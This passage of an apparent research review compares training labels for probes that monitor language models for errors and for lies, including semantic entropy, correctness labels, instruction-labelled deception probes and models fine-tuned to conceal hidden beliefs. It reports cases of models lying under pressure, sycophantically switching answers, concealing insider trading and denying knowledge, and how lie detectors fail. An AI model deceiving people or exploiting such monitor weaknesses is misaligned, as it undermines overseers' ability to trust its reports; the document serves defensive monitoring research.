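| TriviaQA, Ministral-8B | 0.823 | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.788 |
| BioASQ, average of the models | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.744 | 0.732 |
| MedicalQA, average of the models | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.662 |

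On TriviaQA, sampled entropy scored higher than the correctness probe on Llama and Ministral, lower on Qwen, and tied with it on Gemma. With 150 test questions, most of these scores have a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points, so the 4.4-point difference on Qwen could be due to chance.

The probe trained on correctness outperformed the probe trained on entropy in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set. It led by an average of about 6 points on TriviaQA and 5 on MedicalQA but had no average lead on BioASQ, whose yes-no questions had made entropy easy to predict in the 2024 experiment. Kossen and colleagues found the two labels about equal on familiar data. They graded short answers by word overlap, so better grading by Phillips and colleagues may explain part of the difference. Phillips's group tested each probe on the question set it was trained on, so their results don't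 bear on the entropy probe's 2024 lead on unseen sets.

### The cluster at zero entropy

Many of Qwen's answers to TriviaQA questions had an entropy at or near 0, and these included both right and wrong answers. An entropy threshold can't separate answers that have the same score. The correctness probe gave these answers a wide range of risk scores, and the wrong ones often scored higher.

Clusters like this form partly because ten samples give only a coarse measure of entropy. The smallest possible value above 0 is 0.33 nats, which comes from nine matching answers and one different one. If a model gives its most common answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree in 60% of cases, but fifty will all agree in only 8%. Extra samples therefore reveal some errors that look fully consistent with only ten, but they don't help when the model almost never gives another answer.

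Wrong answers with zero entropy limit how far an entropy threshold can reduce the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 300 are wrong. Of the wrong answers, 120 have zero entropy, as do 500 of the 700 right ones. The strictest usable threshold accepts all 620 zero-entropy answers, and 120 of them (19%) are wrong. A looser threshold adds answers from the other 380, of which 180 (47%) are wrong. No entropy threshold can bring the error rate below 19% as long as higher-entropy answers are wrong at least as often as zero-entropy ones. Rejecting some of the 620 at random wouldn't help, because it would remove right and wrong answers in proportion.

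Even a weak second signal can lower this floor on the error rate. Suppose a correctness probe flags half of the 120 confident errors and a fifth of the 500 confident right answers. If the system withholds the flagged answers, it accepts 60 wrong answers and 400 right ones, and its error rate falls from 19% to 13%. However, it also withholds 100 right answers that it would otherwise have accepted. Such a flag has an AUROC of 0.65, about what Cheang and colleagues' correctness probes scored on errors based on real associations.

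Phillips and colleagues found a floor on the error rate for Ministral on BioASQ. Entropy thresholds couldn't bring the rate down to 15% unless the system abstained on nearly every question. When the team chose a threshold that met a strict error target on one set of questions, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above that target. Adding the correctness probe lowered the floor and brought the actual rate closer to the target. However, over targets from 5% to 30%, adding the probe to sampled entropy reduced the average gap between target and actual rate only from 0.071 to 0.061. That difference is well within the noise, so any benefit is probably concentrated at the strict targets.

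### What combining the scores gains

When sampling is impractical for a monitor, the useful combination is the entropy probe with the correctness probe. Together they beat the entropy probe alone in nine of the twelve cases and the correctness probe alone in nine. The average gain over the better single probe was about 2 points on TriviaQA, 1 on BioASQ and almost nothing on MedicalQA.

Adding the correctness probe to sampled entropy is less clearly worthwhile. AUROC rose in five of the twelve cases and fell in seven, although Phillips and colleagues describe the improvement as broadly consistent. It rose on all three question sets for Qwen, the model on which entropy had failed most visibly. On TriviaQA it fell from 0.884 to 0.863 for Llama and from 0.823 to 0.796 for Ministral.

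A better ranking didn't always make the thresholds more reliable. On Qwen's TriviaQA answers, the combination raised AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910, but the average gap between the target and actual error rates grew from 0.045 to 0.077. On Gemma's answers, AUROC rose by only 3 points, while the gap shrank from 0.215 to 0.057.

The combination failed worst with Ministral on MedicalQA, where it scored 0.628, compared with 0.772 for sampled entropy and 0.569 for the correctness probe. Giving the probe no weight would have kept the score at 0.772. The combination probably did worse because the team fitted it on the same 700 questions as the probe. A probe with thousands of weights fits its training examples much better than new ones, so the logistic regression gives the probe too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it mild. Fitting the combination on questions that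 weren't used to train the probe would remove the bias.

MedicalQA is also hard for any method because the models answered only 17% to 23% of its questions correctly. Suppose a system accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. To keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below e, it needs

b/a ≤ [e / (1 − e)] × (number right / number wrong).

If at most 15% of accepted answers may be wrong and the model is right 70% of the time, the system can accept wrong answers at up to 0.41 times the rate at which it accepts right ones (b/a). If the model is right 20% of the time, the limit is 0.04, so the system must be over twenty times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, and few detectors come close to that. On Gemma, every method except sampled entropy has the same poor calibration result on MedicalQA, apparently because each abstained on every question.

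### Common misconceptions

The best signal also depends on the type of question. *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli and colleagues, 2024) compared detection methods on six datasets with six models and two prompt styles. Probes did well mainly on mathematical reasoning and tests of truthfulness. Methods that sample several answers had a clear advantage only on knowledge questions. In over 65% of settings, sampling improved AUROC by at most 0.02 over methods that need one answer. The methods' scores were only moderately correlated, and a simple combination of single-answer signals matched or beat the best individual method. Phillips and colleagues' Qwen result is an exception, because the probe did better on TriviaQA, which consists of knowledge questions.

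Confident errors should be most common on tests of truthfulness. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, which a model may have learned as facts. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on this dataset, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. In the paper's main results, for eleven models, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.97. Average entropy on TruthfulQA was 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, so the model was nearly as consistent when wrong.

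Cho and colleagues also trained probes on entropy labels. They report that these probes failed to separate right from wrong answers, but give no figures. The failure may be weak evidence against entropy labels, because the probes read answers supplied by the dataset, and the true and false answers to a question may have shared one entropy label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test may have had the same problem.

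The correctness probes scored much higher on new questions from TruthfulQA than on other datasets. Depending on the model, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 across SciQ, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and FEVER (claims to check). On HaluEval it scored below chance for every model tested, although probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or higher.

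Training the probes on several datasets helped considerably on the five instruction-tuned models, where the average on an unseen dataset rose to between 0.73 and 0.91. On three GPT-2 models it stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The GPT-2 models are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so either difference could be responsible. These results are more hopeful for mixed training than those Azizian and colleagues reported. But all of the test datasets contained fairly ordinary questions, so we still don't know whether a probe trained on such questions can detect misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where entropy is weakest.

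Wording may also have helped the probes. To rule this out, Cho and colleagues put phrases such as "To be precise" before the answers, and the probes still scored 0.926. But the answers themselves didn't change, so the test can't rule out a systematic difference in how the dataset words true and false answers. A text-only baseline would be a better control.

Scores also fell when probes judged the model's own answers. On CommonsenseQA, a hidden-state probe for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers the model chose. The probe's advantage over the model's self-judgement, p(True), was also limited to misconceptions. On three ordinary datasets, p(True) scored between 0.925 and 0.952, within about 0.03 of the probe. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, p(True) scored 0.477 and the probe 0.929.

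### Consistent errors that correctness training misses

Correctness labels don't guarantee that a probe will catch confident errors in the model's own answers. In their MMLU experiment, Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B each question with the options in four different orders, then grouped the questions by whether the model's usual answer changed:

| Qwen's usual answer | Share of answers that were right | Average probe score | Average stated confidence |
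|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer in every order | 98.7% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Changed with the order | 42.0% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Same wrong answer in every order | 4.4% | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Although the probe was trained on correctness, it gave the consistent errors an average 67% chance of being right. It scored them above the changeable answers, which were right almost ten times as often. A reviewer who started with the lowest scores would therefore tend to reach the changeable answers first. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe doesn't detect confident misconceptions.

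The probe scored consistent errors 0.24 lower on average than consistent right answers, so it carries some information about these errors. Agreement across the four orders can't separate the two groups. Part of the gap may come from question difficulty rather than anything specific to the wrong answer, but a monitor can use it either way. The averages don't show how much the two groups' scores overlap, which determines how many errors a threshold would catch.

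Such errors can be a large share of the total even when they come from few questions. Xi and colleagues' fine-tuned students almost never answered 83 of the 1,502 test questions correctly. Judging by the accuracy in each difficulty group, those 83 questions accounted for about a third of all errors. The student trained on the probe's scores stated an average confidence of 0.71 on them.

### Whether later training narrows a model's answers

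After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by rewarding responses that people prefer or that pass a check. If this training makes the model give the same answer each time it is asked a question, entropy becomes less informative. In the example above, the floor was 19% because 380 of the 1,000 answers had some entropy. If every answer became perfectly consistent, the floor would rise to the overall error rate of 30%.

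In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) counted how often ten sampled answers to a question all fell into one group. This happened for 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions when Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs, and for 79% when Liu used embedding similarity. Sampled entropy can't rank the answers to these single-group questions, so its AUROC on them is 0.5 by definition. Token-probability entropy reached 0.603 on the same questions, so a little uncertainty remained visible within each answer.

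Further training increased this consistency by widely varying amounts. The share of questions with a single group was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. In another family of models, Liu measured each stage separately. The share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example responses and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. With a different training recipe, Tulu-3, the share was 0.5%. Base models may also ramble, which would make their answers vary more in wording than in meaning.

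Llama-3.2-3B, which Phillips and colleagues also tested, had a share of 5.5%. The contrast with Qwen fits their finding that sampled entropy worked better than a correctness probe for Llama but worse for Qwen, although they used a smaller Qwen model and different questions.

Liu counted consistent answers whether they were right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) comes closer to measuring confident errors. It compares two small Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, using 256 responses to each question. The entropy of the final answers fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions the original model almost never solved. On the harder questions, the trained models often concentrated on wrong answers. This is good evidence that such training can make errors more consistent, but average entropy doesn't show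 how often a model gives the same wrong answer in every response to a question.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also found that sampled outputs became more alike in meaning and style during reinforcement learning. Training on high-reward examples lowered the entropy of the first token more than training on low-reward ones. The results on hard questions suggest that the model also became more consistent where it was wrong, making entropy a weaker warning of error than if the model had become more consistent only where it was right.

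Training can also make answers more varied. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD. They fine-tuned models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer, expecting the models to vary their meaning as well as their wording when unsure. With a threshold set to accept 80% of right answers, the share of wrong answers accepted on NQ-Open was 33.7% before this fine-tuning and 19.0% after it. On SQuAD the share dropped by about 8 percentage points, to 22.4%.

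The fine-tuning lowered Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69.3% to 60.8%, so the model made more errors, although they became easier to detect. Variety wasn't the only cause of the improvement in detection, because ordinary fine-tuning raised the AUROC of Llama's semantic entropy on NQ-Open from 0.676 to 0.745, while the varied version reached only 0.711. On TriviaQA, a version that used DPO to favour sets of varied answers over repetitive ones kept accuracy at 69.5% and raised AUROC from 0.778 to 0.816. Preference training therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's answers, and its effect seems to depend on which responses developers reward.

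## Labels for monitors of lying and deception

A grader can usually look up the facts that determine whether an answer is correct, but whether the answer is a lie also depends on what the model believes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition of lying used in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by language models. Under this definition, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie.

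Belief and fact can then combine in four ways. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, they are:

| | Model says what it believes | Model contradicts what it believes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief is right | Believes Canberra, says Canberra: honest and correct | Believes Canberra, says Sydney: a false lie |
| Belief is wrong | Believes Sydney, says Sydney: an honest mistake | Believes Sydney, says Canberra: a lie that happens to be true |

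A correctness label does not separate lies from honest mistakes. Suppose a model under pressure gives 600 honest correct answers, 200 honest mistakes, 180 lies that are false and 20 lies that happen to be true. The label marks 380 answers as incorrect, only 180 of which are lies, and it misses the 20 lies that happen to be true.

Semantic entropy is also a poor label for lying, because it is 0 for a lie that the model always tells and high for an honest guess. The model's own judgement of whether its answer is correct is a closer label. Lu found that directions fitted to correctness labels mostly tracked this self-judgement. That is a flaw when monitoring for errors, but it might be useful when monitoring for lies.

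According to *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), most earlier work conflates hallucination with intentional deception. Separating them requires two measurements. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), researchers give a model a prompt that creates pressure to lie, then ask about the same proposition three times without pressure. If the unpressured answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the researchers count the model as having no belief. Otherwise, they score honesty by comparing the pressured answer with the belief shown in the unpressured answers, and report accuracy separately.

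### Instructions as labels

The best-known deception probe was trained without either measurement. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used the instruction as the label. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed the same true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two cases, using the hidden states at each statement's tokens except those at the end.

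Since the statements are identical in both cases, the probe can't rely on their wording or truth. But the label matches the instruction perfectly, so a probe could succeed by detecting an earlier instruction to be dishonest. The model also didn't write the statements, and there is no evidence that it treats a true statement as a lie because of that instruction. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), whose probes use the same design, cites evidence that the choice of system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) accounts for most of such a probe's performance.

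The probe nevertheless did well on some lies that the model chose to tell, such as concealing insider trading from a manager. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the probe's AUROCs on held-out deception as 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?*, they got 96% on role-played deception only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a reply by its average score. Correcting the threshold lowers the figure to 73.2% but doesn't change the AUROCs.

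*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instruction labels with labels from a judge. For one set of replies, Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to be honest or deceptive, and the instruction supplied the label. For the other, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether it had. Probes trained on the judged replies had an AUROC of 0.981 on judged replies and 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes trained on the instructed replies had an AUROC of 1.000 on instructed replies but 0.918 on judged ones.

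Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that the judge's noisier labels made the probe rely less on features of the setting. The first explanation seems more likely to matter, because the model mostly followed the deceptive instructions and the judge would probably have changed few of the labels on those replies. This favours collecting examples of deception that nobody requested, even if their labels are less certain.

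### Different kinds of lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on many kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies that four models produced themselves. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the collection sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the contradicted belief is about. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a response is labelled an instructed lie if the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly on a statement that it otherwise gets right.

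Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on instruction pairs had close to chance balanced accuracy on most of the datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies left alone, measured here at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. A detector that flags nothing scores 0.5, so a low score can result from a badly placed threshold rather than a failure to rank lies above honest replies.

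In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. For Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked the replies well but flagged none of the lies at the standard threshold.

A monitor could detect most of Llama's lies from wording alone, because 125 of the 139 are denials of knowledge. A rule that flags every such denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using hidden states. To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues also scored only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. A judge that reads only the conversation can't tell the lies from the honest replies unless it knows what the model knows.

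They built a detector for these cases without using any lies. They took 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and followed every question with the same denials. The label was whether the model could know the answer. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

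This label is closer to the target than an instruction is, but it also allows a shortcut. A classifier given only the questions could separate the two groups 95% of the time, so the direction might partly reflect the kind of question. The figure was still 86% for a later set of matched pairs.

Labels for lies can also be unreliable when they depend on external facts. In another Liars' Bench dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly when the question is framed as helping someone do harm. When Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the answer key for Llama's replies, the second model disagreed with the key on 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

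A wrong answer key doesn't necessarily make the label wrong, because a model that consistently gave the keyed answer and then changed it under pressure contradicted itself. But a model is more likely to be guessing on a flawed question, and changing a guess isn't lying. This might explain why the disagreements were concentrated among the supposed lies. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much these disagreements affect published results.

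### When truth coincides with the expected answer

Jayabahu used a game to show how a probe for truth can fail as a detector of lies. The system prompt gives a model a secret value, either 0 or 1. The model should report the value truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. On ally trials, the true value is always the answer the task calls for. Training a probe on the true value therefore uses the same labels as training it on the expected answer, so we can't tell from ally trials alone which of the two the probe has learned.

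On rival trials, the labels for the true value and the expected answer are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value, and so 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the true value, which shows that the model still represented the truth despite the first probe's low score.

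The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the value, so the probe might be reading a retained copy of it. The game still shows that testing only on honest replies is not enough. In another version with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

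Von Klinski and colleagues found the same kind of confusion in published probes. They asked models about basic facts under an ordinary system prompt and under one that assigned a persona, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted the persona's false answers as lies because these contradict what the model says by default. In a second test, they placed both the true and the false answers after the persona prompt, so a probe could no longer predict the label from the prompt. In a third, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false answer followed it.

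The AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama-3.3-70B included:

| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
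| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive answers (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict a supplied fact | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last two probes learned from correctness labels. On elementary facts that a model almost certainly knows, such as the country a famous city is in, correctness and belief nearly always agree, so a correctness label can substitute for a belief label. The main difference between the two is that the training data for the last one also included questions where obeying the instruction meant giving a false answer, which separated truth from obedience.

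Its perfect score in the third test is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove that confusion. The persona results are stronger evidence, because the personas didn't appear in training. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

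### General and domain-specific truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked whether models represent all false statements in the same way. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie.

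The first was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and gave a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. The label depends on a change of answer, so it doesn't need an answer key. However, a model might sincerely defer to someone who claims a doctorate in the subject, in which case its answer is not a lie and a good lie detector should not flag it.

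The second kind reversed the usual labels. The prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted its true statements as lies because they violated the user's expectation. Von Klinski and colleagues would count the false statements as lies in a similar situation. No probe can match both sets of labels, so the choice depends on what the monitor is for. Flagging a persona's false claims makes sense if users might believe them, but it may not if everyone understands the pretence.

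A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist, even though probes trained on one domain may not find them. They also removed the general directions from the hidden states and found others that worked in one domain but performed close to chance elsewhere. They think a model has general directions, directions specific to one domain, and many that apply to several domains but not all.

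This is a reasonable way to reconcile the earlier successes and failures. However, the joint probe's training data included every domain in the test, and its labels counted truth as honest in most domains and as lying in one. The probe might therefore combine several narrower signals rather than follow one signal of truth, a possibility Ying and colleagues also raise. A developer needs to know how such a probe does on a kind of lie missing from its training data. Al Zami and colleagues tested this by training probes on all but one of Llama's datasets at a time. The average AUROC was about 0.92 when they set aside the denials of knowledge.

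Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare probes than the cosine similarity that Azizian and colleagues used. Their measure gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary. For two lists of probe weights, v and w, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test hidden states, it is

vᵀΣw / √((vᵀΣv)(wᵀΣw)).

The correlation between two probes' raw scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Perpendicular probes that read duplicate entries have a correlation of 1, even though their cosine similarity is 0. But calculating the correlation requires a probe already trained on the new domain, so a developer can't use it to predict how a monitor will do on lies that have no labels.

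### What a model believes or intends

All these labels assume that researchers can establish what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we lack examples confidently labelled as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three problems.

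Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but it probably doesn't reason about what they will believe. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appears may have learned only to respond to the name. A single transcript can't show whether it has, so researchers would have to change what the listener appears to know and see whether the model changes its behaviour.

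Role-play is another problem, because many tests of deception put the model in a story, such as one where a secret agent conceals a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that prompt with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as if writing fiction. An actor who says something false on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience, and the model may not be either. Smith and colleagues also found that larger, newer models generally considered most MASK prompts unlikely to occur in real use.

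The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. Smith and colleagues think it had probably accepted the claim. But with the MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it identify itself correctly. Labeling by comparing answers across contexts would mark Gemini's false answers as lies in both cases.

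These problems are hard to avoid because people usually infer beliefs from actions and known goals. If a dog wants food and ignores a covered bowl, it probably doesn't know the bowl contains food. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and its only actions in a conversation are more statements.

Examples are easier to collect when the label targets statements the model knows to be false rather than an intention to deceive, because researchers don't have to establish the model's goal, though they still have to establish what it believes. Researchers can also label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning includes a plan to deceive. Such a plan is fairly clear evidence in current models, but this method would label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write its plan down. A probe trained on these labels might also learn to detect the written plan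 instead of the deception.

Probes trained on simple lies may still generalise to strategic ones, as Smith and colleagues accept. But they argue that nobody can test this without reliable labels for strategic deception.

### Models trained to answer wrongly on a cue

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by creating models whose errors they control. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve tasks, so that they answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, Bob's answer is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, so the model should accept 23 + 45 = 68 for Alice and 23 + 45 = 78 for Bob. The researchers know both the right answer and the intended wrong one for every question.

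They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. As in Jayabahu's game, the correct answer and the model's expected output give the same labels during training. On Bob's prompts, probes at suitable layers still mostly matched the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, probes trained on Alice's easiest questions had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hardest. The comparison figures were 0.53 for probes that matched Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes of the truth on Alice's hardest questions.

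The layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers generally followed the truth, while probes on some later layers followed the model's output. Jayabahu found a similar pattern: probes trained on ally trials worked perfectly on rival trials at some earlier layers but reversed at later ones. These results favour reading a middle layer if a developer has only honest examples.

The controlled errors may not be lies, however, because the model may have learned a different rule for prompts containing "Bob" without representing its answer as false. In several tasks, the prompt asks whether Bob thinks something is true. If Bob wrongly believes a city is a capital, "yes" is an honest answer to that question. Mallen and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that probes can recover correct answers when the output is wrong, but weaker evidence that probes detect lying.

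Cooney and colleagues tried to check belief more directly. They fine-tuned 13 models to act on a hidden belief or habit and to deny it when asked. Some, for example, treated every user as female but claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the belief. They also tested whether the models acted on it in new situations, such as choosing French word endings for a user's sentence. The male and female versions built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the belief in 60% of these cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%.

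The researchers trained a probe on instruction labels in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on the original models, when prompts told them to lie, to 0.52 on the fine-tuned models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so much of the failure came from the threshold. The balanced accuracy of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65, and its AUROC on the fine-tuned models was also 0.75. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which that reasoning revealed the belief.

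Cooney and colleagues point out that this selection is hard to avoid. To label a response as a lie, researchers need a way to show what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. The labelled lies are therefore those that at least one method can already detect, and monitors may do worse on lies that no current method can detect.

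## How to choose and check a label for a new monitor

No training label has done best in every experiment, so a developer has to compare the candidates on the monitor's own task. Published guidance only partly helps with this comparison. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described probes built for production use, but trained them on external labels of harmful requests or replies. Their experience can help a developer test and run a probe, but it doesn't show whether an internal label would have worked better.

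The steps below follow an example in which the company and all its figures are invented. The company has a model that answers medical questions in a sentence or two. Clinicians have graded 2,000 of the model's answers as right or wrong, and the company has another 50,000 ungraded questions from users. It wants a monitor that picks out wrong answers for a clinician to review.

### State what the monitor must detect

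The developer first writes down what counts as a positive case, and whether it is a fact about the world, such as a dose being wrong, or about the model, such as the model guessing the dose or stating it against its own belief. An internal label can measure a guess directly but is only a proxy for a wrong dose. This step is the most certain in the procedure because it follows from how the labels are defined.

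Targets that sound alike can need different labels. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on whether a supplied passage supported the model's answer. A medical answer can be right without support from the guideline in the prompt, or wrong because it follows an outdated guideline. The company wants to catch wrong answers, so its scoring label is correctness, but it still has to choose the training label.

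Borderline examples make the definition more precise. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, cybersecurity experts labelled attack requests and harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how a past data breach happened. The company could collect correct answers that look alarming, such as an unusually high dose that is right for a rare condition.

### Measure the grader's mistakes

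To estimate how often clinicians disagree and make mistakes, the company asks a second clinician to grade 200 of the answers without seeing the first clinician's grades. If each clinician independently gets 5% of the grades wrong, they will disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the answers. This count doesn't include answers that both clinicians grade incorrectly.

Grading mistakes pull a probe's measured AUROC towards 0.5. Write A for the true AUROC, a for the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and b for the share marked right that really are right. If the mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores,

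measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5).

Suppose 25% of the answers are wrong and the grader misjudges 5% of both right and wrong answers. Then a is 0.86 and b is 0.98, so a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to score 0.75, and one with 0.70 appears to score 0.67. The probes' ranking stays the same, but the gap between them shrinks. Systematic grading mistakes can do more harm, because a correctness probe can learn the pattern and score higher for it when the same graders label the test set.

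A language model can supply more grades cheaply. Two teams found that a language model's verdicts make better training labels than word overlap, so the finding is fairly firm, although the gain was small when an independent grader did the scoring. The company should first check the language model against the clinicians' 2,000 grades. The 50,000 ungraded questions have no reference answers, so the model would have to rely on its own medical knowledge or retrieved documents, and it could be less accurate on them.

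Salehmohamed and colleagues labelled each answer twice, once with rules based on text matching and sentence similarity and once with a small language model as judge. They found that most disagreements between the two labels were on borderline answers, such as paraphrases and partly supported claims. It is useful for clinicians to review such disagreements, but they should also grade a random sample of the cases where both methods agree, to find mistakes that both methods make.

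### Check whether hidden states predict each label

Next, the company trains one probe per candidate label on the same questions and scores each probe against its own label on held-out questions. For entropy, it can also leave a medical speciality, such as cardiology, out of training and test whether the probe still predicts entropy there, which requires no grades. It can then use the graded answers to check whether high entropy goes with error in that speciality. If the probe predicts errors badly there, the two tests help show whether the probe fails to predict entropy or entropy fails to track error.

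The evidence for this step is moderate. Kossen and colleagues found entropy easier to predict than correctness, and Xi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models learned more from a label that followed the hidden states than from a more accurate one. But a label can be easy to predict for the wrong reason, as with the yes-no questions in BioASQ, so the test is better for rejecting labels than for ranking them.

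The company should collect hidden states using the prompt it will use in production. Srey and colleagues found that asking the models for a one-sentence explanation generally made probes worse on two multiple-choice datasets, even though the models' answers were no less accurate.

Computing entropy for all 50,000 questions would require ten extra answers per question, or 500,000 in total. Llama-2-7B took about 4.3 seconds per answer in the set-up used by Salehmohamed and colleagues. At that speed, generating the answers one after another would take about 25 days, though generating many at once would be much faster. Running their probe took at most 6.7 milliseconds per answer, under 0.2% of the time needed to generate it.

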